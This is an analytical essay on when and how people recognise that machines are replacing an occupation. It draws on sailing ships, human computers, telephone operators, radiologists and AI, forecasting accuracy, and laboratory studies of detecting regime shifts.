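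The fleets of eastern Canada show how hard it is to tell whether owners responded well to steam. By the late 1870s, when steamships already made up almost a third of British tonnage, shipowners in Nova Scotia and New Brunswick had helped make Canada's merchant fleet briefly the fourth largest in the world, before it declined. Fischer and Panting (1985) collected studies of several countries' fleets in *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* and concluded that it remains unclear why some made the change to steam and others failed. One chapter stresses that Nova Scotian owners were never only shipowners and weighed ships against other investments at home. An owner who let his ships wear out and put the money into something else may have responded well without ever buying a steamer.

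Cost also kept people out of steam shipping. In the late eighteenth century a captain often owned the one ship he sailed. Steamers cost more, and companies raised the money for whole fleets by selling shares, so a captain with one ship could see that steam was replacing sail and still be unable to buy a steamer.

### Did the threat of steam improve the sailing ship?

Sailing ships got much better while steam was advancing. Builders made them longer and used iron instead of wood. Labour-saving machinery cut the crew a ship needed to about 30 per cent of its former size, so many sailors could have lost their work to better sailing ships rather than to steamers. New charts of winds and currents helped captains shorten the voyage from England to Australia from 125 days to 92.

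Many writers on innovation believe that competition from steam caused these improvements. They call it the *sailing ship effect* when an old technology improves because a new one threatens it. If the effect is real, a burst of progress in an old technology is a warning that its makers feel threatened. But if the improvements would have come anyway, they are no warning, and they may make owners feel safer than they are.

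Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that other writers had treated as model examples of the sailing ship effect and found it in neither. He thinks the effect is probably rare and that people see it because they know the history only superficially. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, found that sailing ships had modernised before steamers became effective competitors, so competition from steamers can't have caused the modernisation.

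Much of Geels's own account supports Mendonça, even though Geels accepts the effect. Three of the changes it describes can be explained without a threat from steam. British builders turned to iron because wooden ships were approaching a natural limit of about 300 feet and timber was getting scarce and expensive. American builders developed fast clippers because tea lost quality on a long voyage. Ships with iron frames and wooden planks appeared in the 1850s, when steam could compete for freight only on short routes.

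De Liso, Arima and Filatrella disagree in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (2023). They ran a new statistical analysis of the contest between sail and steam and concluded that the effect did occur.

Mendonça himself has found some statistical support for a link in the later period. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, compared the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. Size is a reasonable measure of progress because a larger ship carries each ton more cheaply. A standard test found no evidence that growth in either type of ship predicted growth in the other a year later. They then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and used a more flexible model. This time, steamship growth helped to predict the next year's sailing-ship growth, but the reverse effect wasn't statistically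 significant.

This is weak evidence that steam made builders improve their sailing ships. The researchers had only about fifty years of data, and they turned to the flexible model after finding no link with the standard one. Their estimate of sail's influence on steam was larger than their estimate of steam's influence on sail (7.1 against 5.5), but twice as uncertain, so the results don't establish that the influence ran only one way. Steamers also took the short routes first. If small sailing ships had worked those routes, their disappearance would have raised the average size of the remaining sailing ships, even if builders hadn't improved them.

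Mendonça's argument about timing is therefore the best evidence on either side for the iron hulls and fast clippers. The cause of the later improvements is still unsettled. Whatever the cause, an owner in 1875 could have seen his ships getting better every decade, and he would have been wrong to conclude that they were safe from replacement.

### When did "computer" stop meaning a person?

Until the 1940s a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. In Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, "the computer" is a man writing symbols on squared paper. ENIAC, an American electronic machine completed in 1945, was short for "Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer". By 1950 Turing was writing "human computer" when he meant a person. In about fifteen years the word had come to mean a machine, while many people still did the job.

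Machines had helped human computers for decades before electronic computers arrived. David Alan Grier's 2005 history, *When Computers Were Human*, describes calculating offices that divided long problems into simple steps. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government started in New York in 1938 to employ people who had lost their jobs, had about 450 workers at its largest. A desk calculator could add or multiply two numbers, but a person had to enter them, copy down the answer and know what to do next. The calculator made each human computer faster without making any unnecessary. An electronic computer could also carry out the sequence of steps, which was most of the work that desk calculators had left to people.

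Jennifer Light's 1999 article, *When Computers Were Women*, is about the nearly 200 women who worked as computers for the US Army's ballistics project in Philadelphia during the Second World War. By the Army's figures, a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate a shell's 60-second flight, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. The machine was 2,400 times faster from the start, so nobody could have seen it gradually catch up.

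The comparison leaves out the time it took to prepare ENIAC for a new problem, which meant planning the calculation on paper, then plugging in cables and setting switches. If six people spent two 40-hour weeks on this, they could have worked out 24 trajectories by hand in the same 480 hours. ENIAC would save a great deal of labour on a table of a thousand trajectories but none on a single calculation, so people kept doing small jobs for longer. Similarly, steamers were better than sailing ships only up to a certain distance.

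The Army kept ENIAC secret until February 1946, so most human computers had no chance to learn about it before it worked. The exceptions were six of the Philadelphia women, whom the Army chose in 1945 to set up problems on the machine and who became some of the first programmers. Moving to the new technology early kept them in work but brought them little recognition. Light argues that employers at first saw programming as clerical work for women, and that press reports of ENIAC's unveiling ignored the six.

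People also kept checking the machines' results. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, seventeen years after ENIAC, he asked for Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at NASA, to check the electronic computer's figures for his flight. She did so with a desk calculator. Her colleague Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers, learnt the programming language Fortran and taught it to others. Someone who worked as a human computer in 1946 and followed the news had perhaps ten or fifteen years to learn programming.

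It is much harder to say what happened to those who didn't. Grier and Light wrote histories of the work and didn't trace each worker afterwards. A fall in numbers also doesn't prove that machines were responsible. The Mathematical Tables Project once had 450 people, but only about 25 moved to its successor in Washington when the New York office closed in 1948. The agency that ran it didn't have an electronic computer until 1950, so the end of wartime and Depression-era funding must explain most of the fall.

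### Why did AT&T take decades to replace its operators?

At first, telephone exchanges needed an operator to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By the early 1890s, inventors had a working automatic system in which the caller turned a dial and electrical switches made the connection. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

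According to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), AT&T began to experiment with automatic equipment in 1902, but the equipment compared badly with operators on cost and performance. For the next 15 years only a few independent telephone companies used it. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended it for big cities with several exchanges and advised keeping operators in smaller places. The first AT&T exchange converted to automatic equipment in 1919. The share of the company's telephones with dials reached 32 per cent by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

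The engineers treated big cities differently because operators became more expensive as a network grew. Each new subscriber can call everyone who already has a telephone, so a network with N subscribers has

possible connections = N(N − 1)/2

Connecting calls by hand was harder in large cities. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. The work didn't grow a hundredfold, because most people never call most other people, but operators in a large city had more switchboard positions to learn, and a call had to pass through more of them. The machine therefore matched operators in large cities first. By 1940, 86 per cent of the 100 largest American cities had at least one automatic exchange, compared with 40 per cent of the 500 largest.

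AT&T was measuring the gap between automatic equipment and operators during its delay, unlike a shipowner who waits for steamers to appear on his route. It judged the equipment by the operator's standard and waited about 25 years after the first automatic system, which resembles the mistake that the argument about late recognition predicts. But it kept testing the equipment and changed its advice when the comparison changed.

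After 1917 the reasons for delay were mostly practical. AT&T's regional companies decided for themselves when to convert each exchange. Preparation usually took two to three years, because a company had to get regulatory approval, install the equipment, give every subscriber a dial telephone and print new directories. The Depression reduced investment in the 1930s, and wartime limits on copper then stopped almost all conversions.

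### What notice did the operators get?

An operator's job in a smaller city could end in a few minutes, when workers cut the wires to the switchboard and connected the machine. But the preparation was hard to hide. Regulators had to approve it, and the company handed out dial telephones before the dials worked. Local newspapers nearly always reported the change, partly because readers wanted to know what would happen to the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross used these reports to date the conversions but don't say when each company told its staff. The preparation alone would therefore have given operators at most two to three years' notice.

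In theory that was almost enough time to avoid layoffs. Staff turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, according to AT&T's records. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators that stopped hiring permanent staff would have 60 left after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three. The engineers expected the machine to replace up to 80 per cent of the operators in large cities, which would leave as few as 20. The exchange would have needed temporary workers to keep the switchboard fully staffed until the machine took over.

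High turnover also made the warning less important to most recruits. With turnover at 40 per cent a year, the average operator stayed two and a half years. Unlike a young man considering a lifetime as a teamster, an eighteen-year-old who expected to leave by twenty-one had no reason to avoid a job that might disappear when she was thirty.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after they switched to automatic exchanges, using similar cities that had not switched as a control. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent. Those jobs had made up about 2 per cent of employment in that group.

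Young women who came of working age later were about as likely to have a job as they would have been without the machines. More of them became secretaries and typists, or worked in restaurants. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a shorter account, adds that women aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paid ones. Employment recovered less in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand.

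Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow operators from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. They compared the operators with neighbours of the same age and background, and with operators in cities that had no automatic exchange. Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were less likely to be working, and those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working.

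The researchers could follow only about one operator in six. Their sample probably overrepresents women whose descendants research family history, although the researchers adjusted for this. The losses were modest in absolute terms, because many operators would have left paid work anyway. They fell mainly on the minority who had wanted to make a career of it.

In the 1920s and 1930s, people saw that telephone operators' jobs were disappearing, and many feared that opportunities for young women had gone for good. The switchboard jobs did not return, but young women found other work. For the operators already in the job, the timing of the warning mattered less than whether they could get other jobs that paid as well.

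### How do the dates compare?

The table compares the three cases using the five dates from the sorting-office example. The date of acknowledgement is the hardest to fill in, because there is no good record of when most people accepted that sailing ships and human computers were being replaced.

| | Sailing ships | Human computers | Telephone operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working device | late 1780s, in trials | 1945 | early 1890s |
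| Parity on some task | about 1855 for freight, on routes of 500 miles | 1945, for large repetitive calculations | not settled; between 1902 and 1917 in large cities |
| Wide adoption | 1883, when steam passed half of British tonnage | not settled | 1930s |
| Displacement | 1863–66 for emigrant ships; not settled for freight | not settled | from 1919, city by city |
| General acknowledgement | not settled | not settled | 1920s and 1930s |

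## How often was a predicted replacement a false alarm?

Working horses, sailing ships, human computers and telephone operators are well-studied cases because machines replaced them. Historians rarely write about machines that kept helping a trade without replacing it. A critic can therefore accept every date in the table above and still deny that an early period of assistance is a sign that replacement will follow.

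### How much does a period of assistance tell an observer?

Some invented numbers show what is missing. Suppose 100 technologies might each replace an occupation, and 10 eventually do. Nine of those 10 spend some years as an aid first, but so do 27 of the 90 that never replace anyone. Someone who sees a machine helping is looking at one of 36 technologies, so

chance of replacement given an assistance phase = 9 / (9 + 27) = 25%

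The chance that a machine will replace workers is 10 per cent if we don't know whether it has gone through an assistance phase, and 25 per cent if we know it has. Three out of four machines that go through the phase will therefore remain aids. The 25 per cent figure depends on how common the phase is among machines that replace nobody.

| Assistance phase among the 10 that replace | Assistance phase among the 90 that don't | Chance of replacement, given the phase |
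|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 27 | 25% |
| 9 | 81 | 10% |

In the last row the phase is equally common in both groups, at 90 per cent, so seeing it does not help an observer tell which group a case belongs to. The historical cases of replaced trades can help fill in only the first column. Filling in the second requires studying machines that remained aids.

The answer also depends on how the 100 technologies are chosen. If they came from all patents for would-be replacements, perhaps only one in 100 would replace an established technology, and the 25 per cent in the middle row would drop to about 3 per cent.

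Further evidence can quickly raise the chance of replacement. In the middle row, the phase is three times as common among technologies that go on to replace the old one as among those that don't, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. A second sign with the same ratio would make the odds even, if it were independent of the first. For a shipowner, that sign might have been steamers taking over longer routes every decade.

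Computer-aided mammography was a false alarm. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes trials in the 1990s in which radiologists read breast X-rays more accurately with the software. US regulators approved it in 1998, Medicare (the federal insurance scheme for older people) began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. But when researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the seven clinics using the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

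An observer of mammography in 2010 would have seen good trials, wide adoption and software working beside a person, but the software did not go on to replace the people who read mammograms. Different software might still replace them, much as mobile banking may have replaced bank tellers after cash machines did not.

### Were the alarms of the 1930s and 1960s wrong?

John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected a fifteen-hour working week within a century.

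In the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of American workers had no job, newspapers widely covered Technocracy, a movement led by engineers who believed that machines were making most labour unnecessary. By 1944 unemployment was below 2 per cent, and it rose to only about 4 per cent after the soldiers came home. The machines were still in use, so they can't have been the main cause of the slump.

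The pessimists were wrong that total employment would fall, but they were right about some trades, such as telephone operators, who were losing their jobs to machines in those years. Keynes was wrong mainly about how much less people would work. Output per person in Britain has more than quadrupled since 1930, as he forecast, but full-time workers still work well over twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, points out that people freed from old work moved into jobs nobody had imagined, such as punched-card operator.

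Computers revived the fear that machines would replace workers. In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would let industry produce almost without limit while needing ever fewer workers. The memorandum proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income.

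The memorandum's forecast for the 1960s was wrong in direction. In the five years after it was written, American employment rose from 69 million to 78 million, and unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.5 per cent. Even manufacturing, where the committee had most reason to expect losses, kept adding jobs until 1979.

The US government set up its own commission on automation in 1964, and in 1966 the commission reported that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It found that productivity was growing faster than before the war, but not fast enough to explain the high unemployment of the previous decade, which it blamed on weak demand. Its forecast was more accurate than the memorandum's, although the 1964 tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped create jobs. The late 1960s therefore support the commission's point that demand sets total employment, but they don't show what automation would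 have done in a weaker economy.

The commission expected machines to displace some workers, and it did not tell individuals that their jobs were safe. It recommended public jobs and an income floor for people who couldn't find work.

### What happened to radiologists after 2016?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that "It might be ten years" (quoted in Inside Story). He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He was therefore claiming recognition lag as well as making a forecast, because he meant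 that radiologists were already finished and hadn't noticed.

Ten years after Hinton's forecast, there are more radiologists. The number in Medicare records rose by 17 per cent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives a different count, which rose by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Most of that 12 per cent only kept up with the population, as the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans went from 11.1 to 11.5. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has expanded its radiology staff by 55 per cent since the forecast, but that is far from typical.

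Pay has also risen. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Mousa's slightly earlier figure of $520,000 was 48 per cent higher than in 2015, or roughly 10 per cent higher after inflation.

Growing demand explains the shortage of radiologists better than a belief among young doctors that the occupation will disappear. Caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and young doctors don't seem to be avoiding the field. The number of radiology training posts rose by about a third between 2010 and 2025, and a radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competition for them is among the fiercest in American medicine. For truck drivers, high pay and unfilled posts might mean that young people do expect the occupation to disappear.

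Many radiologists use AI. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval are for radiology. Mousa cites an estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI in their practice in 2024, and AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* gives about 47 per cent among 215 breast-imaging specialists. Use is less widespread for some tasks. The Royal College of Radiologists found that only 11 per cent of British departments use AI to draft reports, the application that departments most often say reduces their workload.

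Hinton was close to right about when a machine would first match a radiologist at some task. In 2017, a year after he spoke, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models perform only one task on one kind of scan. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one.

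Hospitals can't easily use even an accurate model without a radiologist. US regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that reads scans without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover its diagnoses. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists with software would lose those payments as well as take on the malpractice risk.

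Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time on it, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading, and the other work grew in step with the number of scans, hospitals would need

1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

times as many scans to keep every radiologist busy. A 56 per cent increase sounds like a lot, but the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and scanning got faster. So demand could in principle absorb even full automation of reading, although nothing guarantees that it would grow as fast again.

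The calculation doesn't fit every radiologist. Those who do little but read studies could lose much more of their work to AI than the average radiologist. Jeff Chang, who now runs a company that makes AI tools for radiology, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction. That is fair for image analysis, but he has so far been wrong about the direction of jobs. He now expects a radiologist and an AI to interpret most scans together, which is no reason to stop training radiologists. His largest error was treating one task as the whole occupation.

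If a country had followed his advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, it would by now have lost about a third of them, assuming a career lasts about thirty years. A student who entered medical school that year and chose radiology anyway would be finishing training about now, with a choice of well-paid jobs. It will not be clear until the 2050s whether radiology was a good choice for that student's whole career.

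*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) raises a newer worry, that AI may be taking the routine work on which beginners used to learn. Its figures don't test this. They show a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images. O'Donnell and Jones also both work for organisations that run training schemes in the field.

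### How accurate were Frey and Osborne's estimates?

Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper is the best-known attempt to quantify the threat to whole occupations. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could fully take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

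The paper estimated what computers might be able to do "perhaps a decade or two" ahead. It explicitly did not predict how many jobs employers would automate. Cheap labour, regulation or customers' preferences could keep a person in a job that a machine could do. Newspapers nevertheless often reported the estimate as a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear.

Later researchers also lowered the estimate. Workers with the same job title often do different tasks, some of which are hard to automate. Hyee describes a revised OECD method that accounts for these tasks. Under this method, only 10 per cent of American jobs are at high risk, and 14 per cent on average across countries.

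In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) compared employment in 38 occupations across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in every country, and it grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. Within countries, though, employment rose by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones, so the ratio of high-risk to low-risk jobs fell by about a tenth.

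The risk ranking was informative even though the feared job losses didn't arrive. Cavounidis and colleagues found a consistent result using Frey and Osborne's original scores: high-risk jobs grew more slowly. Neither result proves that machines were the cause. Less-educated workers hold many of the high-risk jobs, and the number of these workers fell over the same period, so employers may have had fewer people to hire.

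The OECD test used the OECD's own measure of risk, so it tests the 47 per cent estimate only indirectly. It also ended in 2019, before chatbots were widely used and before the end of the two decades in Frey and Osborne's estimate. The popular version of their estimate was wrong about scope, and its timing can't yet be judged. On the evidence to 2019, it was wrong that the number of at-risk jobs would fall but right that their share of employment would.

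### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Neither famous false alarms nor famous replacements are a fair sample of predicted replacements. Completed replacements are also easy to forget. Weber lists laundresses, meter readers and fire stokers among the workers whose absence people no longer notice, so someone asked for examples may think of radiologists, who are still working, before fire stokers.

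For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, and the team could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years either way. By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded, as did 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent). Random guessing would have scored about 21 per cent.

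A miss can mean a wrong date or an event that never came. After dropping 12 extreme cases, Mullins's tables imply this breakdown of the other 423:

| Outcome by 2018 | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened about when predicted | 152 | 36% |
| Happened at another time | 84 | 20% |
| Had not happened | 187 | 44% |

Mullins concludes that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. That is true of the events that happened, but the other 187 did not, and any that eventually do will also have been predicted too early. If half of the 84 mistimed events came sooner than predicted, only about one forecast in ten gave a date that was too late. Forecasters therefore expected too much change much more often than too little, which fits poorly with the idea that people habitually see change late.

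However, hardly any of the forecasts in the sample are predictions that a machine will replace an occupation. Many concern population or economic growth, where a miss may just mean a wrong number. More importantly, the sample cannot include changes that nobody predicted, so it would leave out the people the recognition argument describes, such as a farmer who never thought about tractors.

Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, at 49 per cent, and expert opinion did worst among the methods with enough cases, at 17 per cent. This gives some support to Andy Jones's habit of extending a steady line, and some reason to discount a prediction like Hinton's. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so they may reflect one unlucky panel. Extending trends can also mislead. Ray Kurzweil relies heavily on exponential trends continuing,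 and Luu, who graded well-known futurists strictly, scored him at 7 per cent.

Other reviews give similar totals. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Among the examples that Open Philanthropy lists from Kahn and Wiener's book, widespread business use of computers is one of the best-rated predictions and human hibernation is one of the worst. Someone who dismissed every forecast because of failures like hibernation would also have dismissed the correct one about computers.

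Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans predicted the effects of new technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. Radiology fits that pattern, since the software arrived without causing the predicted unemployment. But Wise also found that predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. This weakens the case for disbelieving predictions of change by default, at least for general statements about the future.

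### Can an early alarm still be right?

Defenders of a failed alarm often say, sometimes correctly, that it predicted the replacement but got the date wrong. The 1997 New York Fed article that expected fewer bank staff was about a decade early. A farmer who gave up his horses for one of the clumsy tractors of 1910 was also right that tractors would replace horses, but he might have gone bankrupt before the Farmall appeared.

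How much a quiet decade counts against an alarm depends on how quickly the alarm said things would happen. Suppose one person gives an occupation a 20 per cent chance of collapse in any year, and another gives it 3 per cent. The chance that it survives ten years is

0.8¹⁰ = 11% for the first person, and 0.97¹⁰ = 74% for the second.

If the occupation still exists after ten years, the first person's prediction looks wrong, but the second person's has hardly been tested and couldn't be shown wrong for several more decades.

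The defence that a prediction was merely early cannot be refuted if the date can always move. *The Triple Revolution* described a change as already under way in 1964. A supporter who now says it was sixty years early can say in 2060 that it was a century early, so no employment figure could ever refute the prediction. A sceptic's position is just as impossible to refute if they respond to every lost trade by promising new jobs at some unstated time.

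The recognition argument is also hard to disprove because it fits either reaction. If radiologists worry about AI, they have recognised the threat, and if they don't, they have yet to recognise it. Calm is evidence of a recognition lag only if there were good grounds for alarm at the time, and in 2016 the chair of radiology at the Mayo Clinic had grounds for doubt. He told Lohr that his department had not expected AI to replace radiologists because they knew how much the work involved. They set up a group to study AI anyway, and the department now has an AI team of 40.

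Hinton's original forecast had a deadline, the end of 2026. Whether it was a false alarm also depends on the measure, because AI outperformed radiologists on some benchmarks years ago but has not replaced them in hospitals. A checkable forecast needs to name both a measure and a date. For radiology, the measure might be the number of practising radiologists or the share of scans that hospitals report without a doctor's signature.

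## What do experiments show about how people detect change?

In a laboratory, the researcher decides when a change happens and can calculate how strong the evidence for it is at every moment. This avoids the hardest part of measuring a recognition lag in history, which is deciding when the evidence became convincing. These experiments have found that people notice change too late in some conditions and too early in others.

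Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people detect a *regime shift*, a lasting change in the process that produces the signals they observe. A computer drew coloured balls one at a time, starting each trial with a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each ball, people estimated the chance that the switch had happened. Massey and Wu mention a technology becoming obsolete as a real example of a change that doesn't reverse.

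### How strong is the evidence after two blue balls?

Each version of the task has two parameters, the chance of a switch before each draw (q) and the clarity of the signals (d). Clarity is how many times more likely a draw from the blue bin is to be blue than a draw from the red bin. If one bin is 90 per cent red and the other 90 per cent blue, d is 9, and if those shares are only 60 per cent, d is 1.5. The screen showed people the chance of a switch and the contents of both bins throughout.

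Suppose P is the chance that the switch has already happened. Before the next ball this chance rises a little, because the computer may switch now:

prior = P + (1 − P)q

The ball then changes the odds, which are the chance that the switch has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't:

new odds = prior / (1 − prior) × d after a blue ball, or × 1/d after a red one

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If q is 10 per cent and d is 9, the prior for the first ball is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. A blue ball multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them even. The prior for the second ball is then 55 per cent, and another blue ball raises the odds to 11 to 1.

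| Balls so far | Chance of a switch if q = 10% and d = 9 | Chance of a switch if q = 1% and d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 50% | 1.5% |
| Blue, blue | 92% | 3.7% |
| Blue, blue, red | 58% | 3.1% |

After the same two blue balls, a switch is very likely in the first case and still very unlikely in the second. Someone who judged by the balls alone and answered 40 per cent both times would be much too slow to accept the change in the first case and much too quick in the second.

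### When do people react too little or too much?

Massey and Wu expected roughly this mistake. Their hypothesis, *system neglect*, is that people respond mainly to the signals and pay too little attention to how often change happens and how reliable the signals are. If so, people should tend to underreact when change is likely and signals are clear, and overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy.

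In the first study, 40 people each judged 18 sequences of ten balls and earned money for accuracy. The chance of a switch ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, and d ranged from 1.5 to 9. When change was most likely and signals were clearest, a blue ball should typically have raised people's estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by 12. When change was least likely and signals were noisiest, the increase should have been 5.6 points but was 2.2.

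The shortfall in points was larger with clear signals, as the hypothesis predicts. But people's typical answers were too cautious in 11 of the 12 conditions, and they made a slightly smaller share of the correct rise in the noisiest condition (39 per cent) than in the clearest (50 per cent). The study's better support for the hypothesis comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to the whole sequences. Their estimates imply that people treated a signal with a d of 1.5 as if its d were about 2.1, and one with a d of 9 as if its d were about 5.5.

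The second study is more convincing, because Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls for which the correct answers were nearly the same. Three red balls followed by three blue ones look like a switch, but with a d of 1.5 and a 5 per cent chance of switching, the correct answer is only 41 per cent. Two blue balls scattered among four red ones look much less like a switch, yet the correct answer is about the same with a d of 4 and a 15 per cent chance of switching. People tended to answer too high when change was rare and signals were noisy, and too low when change was likely and signals were clear. Of the 32 students, 29 showed this pattern in most comparisons. A habit of giving cautious answers near 50 per cent can't explain the pattern, since the correct answers were all close to 50 per cent.

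In the third study, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball, and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. To earn the most, they should have started predicting blue as soon as the chance that the balls were coming from the blue bin passed 50 per cent. They started when that chance was only 11 per cent on average in the noisiest and most stable condition, and 90 per cent in the clearest and least stable one.

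The 90 per cent figure makes the delay look longer than it was. In that condition, a single blue ball raises the chance of a switch from about 20 to about 70 per cent, so nobody could start at exactly 50 per cent. A second blue ball raises it to about 97 per cent, so the average delay was probably about one ball. Across all conditions, people changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than they should have, so overreaction was the more common mistake in this task.

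Massey and Wu give a business example of each error. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers adopting an X-ray-based manufacturing method and shifted significant resources to it, but the industry did not follow. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. Massey and Wu rightly advise caution about both examples, because neither company's managers had known values of q and d to work with.

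### Does practice help?

People in these studies saw a new combination of q and d in every trial, which may have made the task harder to learn. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) therefore gave each of 240 students twenty trials with the same combination, and told them after each trial whether and when the switch had happened.

The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for perfect use of Bayes' rule and $8.00 for answering 50 per cent every time. This time people clearly overreacted in the noisiest and most stable conditions, as well as underreacting in the clearest and least stable ones. Practice reduced the errors only modestly, and mostly where signals were clear. In the last four trials, 40 of the 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the direction that system neglect predicts.

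Li and colleagues think the quality of the feedback explains who learnt. When signals are noisy, the response that would have earned most in one trial can lose money in the next, so being told what it was doesn't help much. They add that feedback in ordinary life is usually later and vaguer than in their experiment. A worker may live through only one or two technological transitions, and can misjudge even familiar work, as software developers did when they estimated how AI tools had changed their own speed.

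In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) repeated the task with 30 people inside a brain scanner and found the same pattern. Participants treated a 1 per cent chance of a switch as if it were about 4 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance as if it were about 7 per cent.

In the reviews published by the journal, eLife, one reviewer doubted the explanation. The reviewer argued that people are bad at reasoning with numerical probabilities and might pull each number they are given towards the average of all the numbers in the experiment. Either problem would make them distinguish too little between conditions, even if they weren't concentrating on the signals. Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 studies had found the same pattern when people only predicted colours, and when the correct answers were matched.

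That reply deals with how people report probabilities, but not with averaging. The 2025 learning study is better evidence on averaging, because each student saw only one combination of q and d. The pattern was weaker than in 2005 but still there, so averaging within the experiment can explain only part of it. People may still have come to the experiment with an idea of how often things change. If so, someone whose trade has stayed the same for thirty years might start out thinking change is very unlikely.

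### Which condition does a technological transition resemble?

The early years of a transition resemble the noisy, stable condition. Most inventions that might replace a trade never do, as the base-rate example showed, and a good trial or a few years of helping workers is weak evidence that a particular invention will. The experiments therefore predict overreaction in these years, including false alarms such as Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists.

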